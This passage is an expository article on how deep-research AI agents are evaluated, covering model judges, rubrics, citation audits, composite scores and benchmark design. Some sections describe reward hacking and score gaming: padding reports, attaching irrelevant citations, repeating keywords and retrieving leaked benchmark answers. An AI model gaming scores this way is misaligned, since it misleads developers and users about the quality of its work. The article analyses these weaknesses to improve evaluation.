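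A similar caution applies to *DR-Arena* (2026), an automatic contest between research agents. Its ranking of six agents had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the Search Arena leaderboard, which is based on human preferences. With so few agents, this means the two lists differ only in the order of two neighbouring agents. This agreement supports DR-Arena's ranking of those six but doesn't show how often its judge picks the better of two reports.

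Averaging scores across tasks reduces only random errors. If a judge gives long reports higher scores and one agent always writes long ones, that agent will have an advantage on every task, and adding tasks will make the wrong ranking look more certain.

### What experts can add to a judge's instructions

Han and colleagues tested whether better instructions bring judges closer to experts. Two experts in the relevant field rated each of 45 reports. Five language models then rated the same reports, first with a plain request for an overall judgment and then with three additions, one at a time:

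- a set of broad dimensions, such as whether the analysis is sound
- a fixed rubric of 101 detailed items
- guidance from an expert on what a good report on that particular task should contain

| Averages for the five judges | Correlation with experts | Change | Spread between judges | Agreement among judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 0.63 | | 0.16 | 0.46 |
| With dimensions | 0.66 | +0.03 | 0.11 | 0.32 |
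| With detailed rubric | 0.64 | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| With expert guidance | 0.73 | +0.09 | 0.06 | 0.55 |

The spread is the standard deviation of the five correlations. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement among judges, where 1 means full agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The two experts' ratings correlated at 0.81.

The detailed rubric did not help by itself. With only 45 reports, changes of 0.02 or 0.03 could easily be due to chance. But if the judges' main problem had been vague instructions, 101 extra items should have helped more. The expert guidance helped much more, presumably because it supplied knowledge the judges lacked. It also halved the spread between the five judges, so the choice of judge mattered less.

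The model judges agreed less with one another after the team added dimensions, although their average correlation with the experts rose slightly. Agreement between models is therefore a poor substitute for comparing them with people.

An expert has to write the guidance for every task and another has to review it, so a benchmark that uses it still depends on experts, although they don't have to read every report.

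### Judging an argument

A report's facts can all be right even when its conclusion doesn't follow from them. In *ReportLogic*, Zhao, Huan and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models detect this problem. They define good reasoning as reasoning a reader can trace, understand and verify, and divide it into eight dimensions, such as consistency, sufficient evidence and explicit links between evidence and conclusions. They criticise one report for attributing the growing demand for laboratory devices to "policy support" without explaining how any policy leads people to buy them.

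Three trained experts compared pairs of reports on the same question, and the majority decided which report had the better reasoning. Sixteen models then judged each pair twice, with the reports in reverse order the second time. A model was counted as correct on a pair only if it picked the experts' choice both times. A judge that chose at random would be correct about 25% of the time.

The questions came from research benchmarks, the Chinese question-and-answer site Zhihu, and Quora. These are the results for some of the models and for LogicJudge, a smaller model that Zhao and colleagues trained for the task:

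| Correct in both orders | Benchmarks | Zhihu | Quora |
|---|---|---|---|
| LogicJudge | 74.5% | 75.0% | 73.0% |
| Qwen3-Max | 73.5% | 71.7% | 69.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking mode | 65.7% | 41.9% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5 | 62.8% | 71.6% | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.6% | 70.8% | 34.0% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 46.1% | 56.7% | 51.7% |

LogicJudge came first on all three sets, but it led by one pair out of 102 on the benchmark questions. Those 102 pairs come from only 17 questions.

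Thinking modes, which let a model reason at length before it answers, did not reliably help. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the extra reasoning adds noise. But Gemini fell from 74.0% to 41.9% on Zhihu, a much larger change than it showed elsewhere, so a technical fault also seems possible.

Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote a rubric for each pair, with a question to answer and examples of good and bad reasoning. In a test on 200 pairs, people and models agreed more when they had these rubrics. Pairwise agreement among the experts was 70.1% without a rubric, 78.7% with general definitions and 81.7% with the specific rubrics.

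Some of this gain may come from everyone looking for the same things. If a rubric omits a flaw, three experts who follow it can all miss the flaw and still agree perfectly. The experts who set the correct answers also used the specific rubrics, so a model with the same rubric had an advantage over one without it.

### Length, style and missing steps

Zhao and colleagues also altered 300 reports to see what misleads judges. In some, they changed the presentation but not the argument. Two people checked that the changes added no new content.

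Judges often preferred the altered reports, though they should have had no reason to. Lengthening a report by restating its points was the most consistently effective change. Adding headings and numbering also swayed some judges, as did labelling existing statements as "evidence". Adding cautious wording had the least effect. LogicJudge was less affected by most of these changes, but added length could still sway it.

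Other alterations damaged the reasoning in one specific way, for example by removing the step that connects a cause to its effect. DeepSeek-V3 was the worst at detecting such damage. OpenAI's o3 was also fairly weak at detecting missing steps, possibly because it filled them in itself. A model that is good at reasoning can infer what the writer meant, but a judge needs to detect that the writer didn't explain it.

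A judge's agreement with experts also depends on the order in which it sees the texts. When Du and colleagues swapped the positions of the report and the reference in RACE, pairwise agreement with experts fell from 71.3% to 69.6%. Judging in both orders and averaging the results reduces this problem but doubles the cost.

### Choosing a judge

In *LiveResearchBench*, Wang, Ming and colleagues (2025) compared three candidate judges before scoring 17 research systems on 100 tasks. They kept Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 and averaged their scores. They dropped Claude 4 Sonnet because its agreement with experts was low and inconsistent, which is consistent with its weak results in *ReportLogic*. The older Claude 3.7 Sonnet did nearly as well as Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge for RACE, so not every Claude model has this problem.

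When asked for a single rating from 0 to 10, even the best language-model judges agreed with people less than 60% of the time. They would rate a report as good overall and then miss its faults. Wang and colleagues got better results from yes-or-no checklists, side-by-side comparisons, and asking the judge to list specific errors so that a program could calculate the score.

They report very high agreement with experts for these methods:

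| | What the judge does | Reported agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Presentation | Answers 10 yes-or-no questions | 98.3% |
| Coverage | Answers yes-or-no questions about the task | 100% |
| Depth of analysis | Compares two reports | 92.5% to 95% |
| Consistency | Lists contradictions | 82% |
| Missing citations | Lists claims without a proper source | 85.9% |

These percentages overstate how closely each model matches the experts. For presentation, an expert answered 300 checklist questions, then read the answers and reasons from all three models and chose the best. The 98.3% is the share of cases in which the expert preferred Gemini, GPT-5 or both. Because the questions were yes-or-no, one of those two models had to match the expert whenever they disagreed. They disagreed on about 16% of the presentation questions, and those cases could hardly count against the pair. The figures for each model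 alone, 95% for Gemini and 85% for GPT-5, are more informative. Reading a model's reasons may also have persuaded some experts to accept its answer.

The figures for consistency and missing citations have a different limitation, because they measure only the judges' precision. People checked 128 problems of each kind that the judges had listed, and agreed that 82% of the contradictions and 85.9% of the citation faults were real. Nobody searched the reports for problems the judges had missed, so the number missed is unknown.

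Counting errors may also bias the score towards short reports, even though judges often prefer longer ones in direct comparisons. A report loses about 10 points for every two contradictions on the list, regardless of its length, and a longer report has more opportunities for contradictions.

### Repeated runs and divided experts

The same judge can also give different verdicts on the same report, as the repeated marking in *FinResearchBench II* showed. Averaging the results of several runs reduces this variation but doesn't correct a preference for length, which is present in every run.

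Experts sometimes disagree so much that they have no common opinion for a judge to match. Du and colleagues removed 13 of the 50 tasks for this reason before calculating the correlations within tasks. On those 13, the reports' average scores differed by less than random disagreement among the experts would normally produce. The correlation of 0.60 for RACE therefore covers only the other 37 tasks, and would probably be lower across all 50.

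Removing such tasks makes sense for testing a judge, because disagreeing with a divided panel doesn't show that the judge is bad. But RACE still gives every report on those 13 tasks a score to two decimal places. If the Lopez report scored 53.3 and a rival scored 52.8, three experts might well disagree about which was better.

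## Combining the measures, and raising scores without better reports

People choosing between two agents would like a single score, but separate measures often rank the agents differently. The Decoder reported on a test of 13 agents in which Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro agent had the best report quality (50.95 on RACE) and OpenAI's o3 agent had the highest citation accuracy (65.98%). In DeepResearchEval, Wang and colleagues also rated Gemini's reports highest for quality, while Manus had the largest share of correct statements. Combining the measures requires deciding how much each one counts, and developers can then look for the easiest way to raise the combined score.

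### Four changes to the Lopez report

The table below has the invented report's scores next to those of four altered versions.

- Padded: the agent adds ten trivial, uncited sentences about Maria Lopez, 50 words in all.
- Cut: the agent deletes the four claims with bad citations and the four uncited ones, 500 words in all. Assume that two of the requirements the report had met depended on these claims, and that three of the claims matched facts on the researchers' list.
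- Uncited: the agent keeps every sentence but removes the four bad citations.
- Repaired: an editor finds the right pages for the four badly cited claims and deletes the two claims about the surgeon, which took up 40 words.

| | Original | Padded | Cut | Uncited | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts per 1,000 words | 10.0 | 14.6 | 8.0 | 10.0 | 9.2 |
| Citation accuracy | 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
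| Effective citations | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Supported share of all claims | 60% | 40% | 100% | 60% | 78% |
| Subject matching precision | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Coverage score | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Nugget recall | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Verification confidence is missing because it would require the number of sources that agree on each claim.

Padding raises density, but it also raises subject matching precision, because all ten new sentences are about the right Lopez. Cutting the hard claims brings both citation percentages to 100%. It lowers subject matching precision, even though it adds no facts about the surgeon, because the two wrong claims are now out of 12 instead of 20.

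*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do scientific research, points out that FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore all leave out of their calculations any claim that a report omits or states too vaguely to check. An agent could therefore keep the subject of a hard claim and drop the part that might be wrong, for example by writing that a firm's sales "grew strongly" instead of giving a figure.

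Only the repaired version has a higher count of effective citations than the original, but its density is lower. An evaluator who looked only at density would prefer the report that still includes the surgeon.

### An average, a product or a set of minimums

An evaluator has to put the measures on the same scale before combining them. Density has no natural maximum, so suppose that 20 or more facts per 1,000 words counts as 1. The next table gives the plain average and the product of density, citation accuracy, subject matching precision and coverage. It also gives the result of setting a minimum for each: 8 facts per 1,000 words for density, 0.80 for citation accuracy, 0.95 for subject matching precision and 0.60 for coverage.

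| | Average | Product | Minimums missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.71 | 0.24 | Citation accuracy, subject matching |
| Padded | 0.78 | 0.36 | Citation accuracy, subject matching |
| Cut | 0.68 | 0.17 | Subject matching, coverage |
| Uncited | 0.78 | 0.32 | Subject matching |
| Repaired | 0.79 | 0.32 | None |

An average lets a gain on one measure hide a weakness on another. In this example, adding ten empty sentences raises the score almost as much as finding four correct sources and removing the material about the wrong person. The result also depends on the scale for density, which is arbitrary. If full marks required 40 facts per 1,000 words instead of 20, the padded report's score would drop to 0.69 and the repaired report's to 0.73.

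The padded report comes first even though the factors are multiplied, which is supposed to prevent this because one very low factor drags the whole score down. A product responds to percentage changes, and padding raised density by 46%. The product also doesn't show which factor raised the score.

Minimums give the most sensible result in this example, since only the repaired report passes. But the result depends heavily on where the evaluator sets them. With a minimum of 0.90 for subject matching, the uncited version would also pass, even though it includes the surgeon. Minimums also ignore differences among passing scores, so a report that covers 60% of the requirements gets the same result as one that covers all of them.

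### How Dr. Bench multiplies its scores

*DR. BENCH* (2025), a benchmark of 214 report-writing tasks, uses a product:

score = 100 × quality × (1 − drift) × trust boost

Quality is the average of two rubric scores, one for the specific task and one for reports in general. Drift measures how far a report strays from the topic. Experts choose five keywords that a report should use and five that suggest it is off topic. A program counts them, a judge model rates their relevance, and missing keywords get 70% of the weight. The trust boost rises from 1 toward 1.2 as the report cites more of the pages, or at least the websites, that experts listed as trustworthy.

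| | Quality | 1 − drift | Trust boost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen research agent | 0.635 | 0.525 | 1.029 | 34.6 |
| Perplexity research agent | 0.618 | 0.527 | 1.024 | 33.5 |
| OpenAI o3 research agent | 0.618 | 0.518 | 1.017 | 32.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 0.671 | 0.467 | 1.015 | 32.1 |
| GPT-5 with web search | 0.556 | 0.459 | 1.038 | 27.3 |

Kimi-K2 wrote the best reports according to the rubrics but came fourth, because its keyword score was 11% below Qwen's. A reader who saw only the combined scores, 32.1 and 34.6, would probably assume that Qwen's reports were better. Whether they were depends on how well a keyword count measures the quality of a report. For a task on electric vehicles, the keyword "fuel cars" counts against a report, although a comparison with petrol cars could be useful. An agent that knew the scoring rule could also raise its score by repeating likely keywords.

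The trust boost has almost no effect on scores. GPT-5 had the highest boost of the 13 systems tested, but removing it would lower GPT-5's score by only one point, to 26.3. The boost also doesn't test whether a listed page supports the claim that cites it. In practice, the first two of the formula's three qualities decide the ranking.

### ClaimProbe and stable rubric scores

Wu (2026), in *Redesigning and Auditing Deep Research Writing for Faithful Reports*, examined what rubric scores miss. The paper's audit, ClaimProbe, splits a report into claims and compares them with the evidence the agent retrieved. It has four measures:

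- hallucination, for claims that the evidence does not support
- misattribution, for claims credited to the wrong source
- citation hygiene, for whether the citations themselves are in order
- necessary-fact recall, for how many of the facts that the answer needs reached the report

The first two are easy to confuse. Zhan and colleagues separate them by checking a cited claim twice. The checker first looks for support on the cited page. If it finds none, it searches everything the agent retrieved. Support on another page makes the claim misattributed, and no support anywhere makes it fabricated. They then add the two:

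grounding error rate = (fabricated + misattributed) / all claims

Suppose another page in the agent's files supports three of the four badly cited claims about Lopez. Then, of the 16 cited claims, three are misattributed and one is fabricated, so the error rate is 25%.

Comparing a report with the retrieved evidence tests the writing separately from the searching. It doesn't penalize the writer for leaving out a fact the agent never found, so a report could score well on necessary-fact recall and badly on a list of nuggets drawn from the whole web. Like other checks against retrieved pages, the audit would miss the claims about the surgeon.

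Wu found that strong research systems could leave out key evidence and misattribute claims while their rubric scores stayed stable. This is plausible because a wrong link or a missing date may not change whether a report meets a criterion such as "explains how Lopez came to run the firm".

Wu then replaced only the writing step in three existing research systems with ClaimWriter, which extracts facts from the sources, assigns them to an outline based on the question, and drafts each section from claims that remain linked to their sources. Hallucination fell by a factor of 2.6 to 4.5, and necessary-fact recall rose by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7. Overall report quality stayed largely the same, so a developer who tracked only a quality score would have seen little reason to adopt ClaimWriter.

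ClaimWriter and ClaimProbe come from the same paper and both work with claims linked to sources, so the audit may suit this writer particularly well. But the result agrees with Hirsch and colleagues' finding that most errors in AI-Q's finished reports began with the agent that assembled the text. They located errors by collecting all of an agent's inputs and outputs, then checking the outputs against those inputs alone. A mistake therefore counted against an agent only if the agent added it, not if it repeated the mistake from its notes.

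ClaimWriter's links also help when a source changes. ClaimWriter carried a higher share of changed facts into the revised reports than the other updating methods Wu compared, and it was more cost-effective.

### Rubrics that can notice a wrong fact

How well a rubric detects false statements depends partly on what its writer knew. *DEEPRUBRIC* paired each of 750 reports with a copy in which three to five facts, such as names and dates, were replaced with plausible errors. A judge scored both versions with two rubrics, one written from the question alone and the other from evidence gathered beforehand. The question-only rubric failed to score the original higher in 99 pairs (13.2%), and the evidence-based one failed in 46 (6.1%).

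The true report usually scored higher even under the weaker rubric, which seems better than Wu's findings would suggest. But the test only measures which version scores higher, so a tiny difference is enough. Someone scoring a single report has no nearly identical true version to compare it with, and several false facts might lower its score by too little to notice.

Measures can also move in opposite directions. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026) describes how OpenAI's o3 research agent revised its reports on ten ResearchRubrics tasks. Its first drafts scored 76.0 for coverage, 59.0 for citation faithfulness and 98.9 for presentation. These are the changes after one revision:

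| Change in points | Coverage | Citation faithfulness | Presentation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent reviewed its own report | +0.5 | −21.7 | 0.0 |
| It received feedback on content | −11.3 | −4.6 | −3.3 |
| It received feedback on format | −2.4 | −14.3 | +1.1 |

After the agent reviewed its own work, its coverage improved slightly, but its citation score fell by 21.7 points. Anyone who tracked only coverage would have kept the new draft. The test covered only ten tasks, so the exact figures don't mean much, but the fall in the citation score is large.

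### Training agents on the scores

Developers also use rubrics to train agents, which makes these weaknesses more important. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a judge scores each attempt, and training makes the model more likely to repeat what scored well. If the judge rewards padding, the model can learn to pad its reports even though no one intended it.

Mei, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*, use a simple reward:

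reward = criteria met / all criteria

The model writes four responses to each task. The software compares each response with the group:

advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

A positive advantage makes the model more likely to write in that way again. For example, four reports on Lopez might be marked against ten criteria. Three meet seven criteria each, and the fourth meets an eighth by mentioning her university in passing. The group average is 0.725 and the standard deviation is 0.043, so the fourth report's advantage is 0.075/0.043, or about 1.7. Its advantage would also have been about 1.7 if it had met all ten criteria through much better research, because its larger lead over the average would have been divided by a larger standard deviation. Training can therefore reinforce a trick that earns one criterion as strongly as a real improvement.

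Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, warn that noisy or incomplete rubrics can lead to reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing the task better. To address this, they trained a model to write rubrics that match human preferences. At least three experts compared each pair of reports, covering more than 5,000 questions. A rubric scored +1 if it rated the experts' preferred report higher and −1 if it didn't.

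This ties the reward to human judgment, but only of the qualities the experts assessed. They were told to consider qualities such as usefulness, coherence and completeness, and the team had already removed reports with evident factual errors. The rubrics therefore probably capture what readers like about a report better than whether its citations support its claims. Agents trained on them improved on DeepResearch Bench, but Lv and colleagues used its four quality dimensions, which do not involve checking the sources.

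Warnings about superficial compliance are more common than direct evidence of it. The clearest measured case is Thomson Reuters's smaller model, which was quicker to learn to attach citations than to choose relevant ones.

Mei and colleagues found a different side effect when a model wrote the rubrics for its own training. After the first round, the model did better on exam-style reasoning questions but worse on research tasks. Two more rounds largely restored the balance. The reward had presumably favoured what the model could already recognise as good.

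Developers can also fit a system to a benchmark without training on its rubrics. For example, LongCat led two public benchmarks after its team had tested design choices on some of the benchmarks' questions. On the team's own private benchmark, it ranked second of four systems with a score of 76.04, according to the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report*. This is weak evidence of overfitting, because the private questions may have suited a rival better.

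### The case for rubric training

Training an agent to write reports is hard without rubrics, because an open question has no single right answer to reward. A rubric also gives partial credit, so the model can learn from a report that meets four criteria out of ten.

Training with rubrics that change along the way has given good results so far. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) used this method to train an open research agent in *DR Tulu*. According to Ai2's documentation for the model, *DR Tulu 8B*, the agent's average over seven benchmarks rose from 56.0 before this training to 63.7 after it, with gains on all seven. Its score on DeepResearch Bench rose from 39.0 to 45.4.

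Changing the rubrics is partly a defence against the problems above. A fixed list of criteria stops being useful once every response satisfies it, and it gives the model plenty of time to find gaps in the criteria. According to *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics for Deep Research*, the later conference version of the paper, the new criteria draw on information the agent has just found and on differences between its responses. This should help the judge check facts and tell the latest responses apart, but comparing responses may not reveal a fault they all share.

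In Mei and colleagues' method, an agent researches each question before writing the rubric, and a criterion can forbid a known error as well as require a fact. They used only 1,000 to 3,000 training examples, compared with 16,000 to 90,000 for the earlier systems they tested against. Their model scored 43.0 on DeepResearch Bench with rubrics written by GPT-5, 3.2 points above the best of those systems.

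DR Tulu was one of those systems, so it scored at most 39.8 in the tests by Mei and colleagues. Ai2 reports a score of 45.4, which would have put DR Tulu ahead. The difference may be due to the simulated search tool that Mei and colleagues used for every system.

Training on claim checks seems safer than training on a general impression of quality. At Thomson Reuters, it also raised the share of claims that the cited sources directly supported, which helps readers even if the citations remained imperfect. Keeping at least one measure out of the reward and using it only for testing is a sensible precaution. If the trained score rises and the untrained one falls, as coverage and citation faithfulness did in the revision test, developers have a reason to read the reports.

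### When the answers are online

An agent that searches the live web may find the benchmark's questions and answers, which can end up in code repositories, papers and forum posts. Searching for the wording of a question may be enough to find them. If an agent can answer half of a benchmark's questions through research and finds leaked answers to a tenth of all the questions, its score rises from 50% to 55% (0.9 × 50 + 0.1 × 100), which is enough to change its place on many leaderboards.

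A citation check would not catch an agent that finds the benchmark's answers online, because a page that contains the answer does support the claim. Evaluators can search the agent's logs for the benchmark's name or for long stretches of a question's text. They can also block known pages, as DeepResearch Bench II does with the expert articles behind its criteria, but the agent could still reach copies that nobody has found yet.

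Even without leaks, changes to the web and to search engines can affect a comparison between two agents tested a month apart.

### Fixed document collections

*BrowseComp-Plus* (2025) replaces the live web with a fixed collection of documents for questions from BrowseComp. According to *CORE* (2026), which uses it for testing, it has 830 questions and 100,195 documents. These include human-verified documents that contain the evidence for the answers, and "hard negatives", which look relevant but don't help.

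Every agent searches the same fixed collection of documents, so evaluators can repeat the test a year later. They can also hold the model constant and change the search tool, or the reverse, to see which limits the score. Because they know which documents contain the evidence, they can tell whether an agent never found the right page or found it and misread it. The search tool can return leaked answers only if the collection contains them, though the model may still have memorised them during training.

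Scores on a fixed collection of documents can still vary by chance. *CAFE* (2026), a method for training search agents with feedback on their searches, raised a small model's exact-match score on BrowseComp-Plus from 6.8% to 7.7%. On 830 questions, that is a gain of about seven correct answers. A gain that small could be due to chance, even though the fixed collection rules out changes in the web as a cause.

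The collection is also much smaller than the web and was built around the questions, with about 120 documents for each. Finding the evidence there is probably easier than finding it among billions of pages. A newer version described in *CORE* uses the same questions with ClimbMix, a general web collection that was assembled independently of the benchmark. ClimbMix has 553 million documents, about 5,500 times as many as the original collection.

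Neither version tests whether an agent can find out what happened last week. *LiveResearchBench*, by Wang and colleagues, instead uses tasks that require up-to-date information from the live web. Its results are harder to repeat, but an agent that does well on old documents may still write outdated reports, so using both kinds of benchmark would make sense.

Some report measures would work well with a fixed collection of documents. If an expert listed every fact about Lopez in the collection, evaluators could calculate recall without accounting for facts elsewhere on the web. They would also know which pages are about the surgeon.

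### Simulated search

Training requires far more searching than testing because the model attempts each task many times. In *DR Tulu 2*, Chen, Faria and colleagues built a simulated search environment to avoid paying for live searches. A research agent explores a collection of documents from a starting point, such as a company or a user's question, and writes a research question and a way to check the answer. The software then predicts what an agent working on that question would search for, fetches the resulting web pages once and stores them. During training, the model searches only these stored pages.

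| | Live web | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Search fees | $4,548 | $17.52 |
| Time spent waiting for searches, per attempt | 186 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Accuracy on the live web after training | 35.4% | 38.2% |

The untrained model's accuracy was 27.5%. Chen and colleagues found that agents trained on local documents did no worse on the live web in any of the three areas they tested (general web search, finance and science), although earlier work had found that they did. With the same questions, adding the predicted pages also worked better than training on a fixed collection such as Wikipedia.

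Training with a weaker simulated search tool produced better results than training with a stronger one. The model trained with the weaker tool searched more persistently and was more accurate when it later used the live web.

The stored pages include only what the software predicted an agent would look for. An unusual search that would work on the real web may return nothing useful, so training could discourage the model from trying such searches. The pages also never change, disappear or contradict an earlier version, all of which an agent has to deal with in real use. Chen and colleagues tested the trained agents on the live web and showed that the skills carried over, but their test scores are as hard to reproduce as those from other live-web tests.
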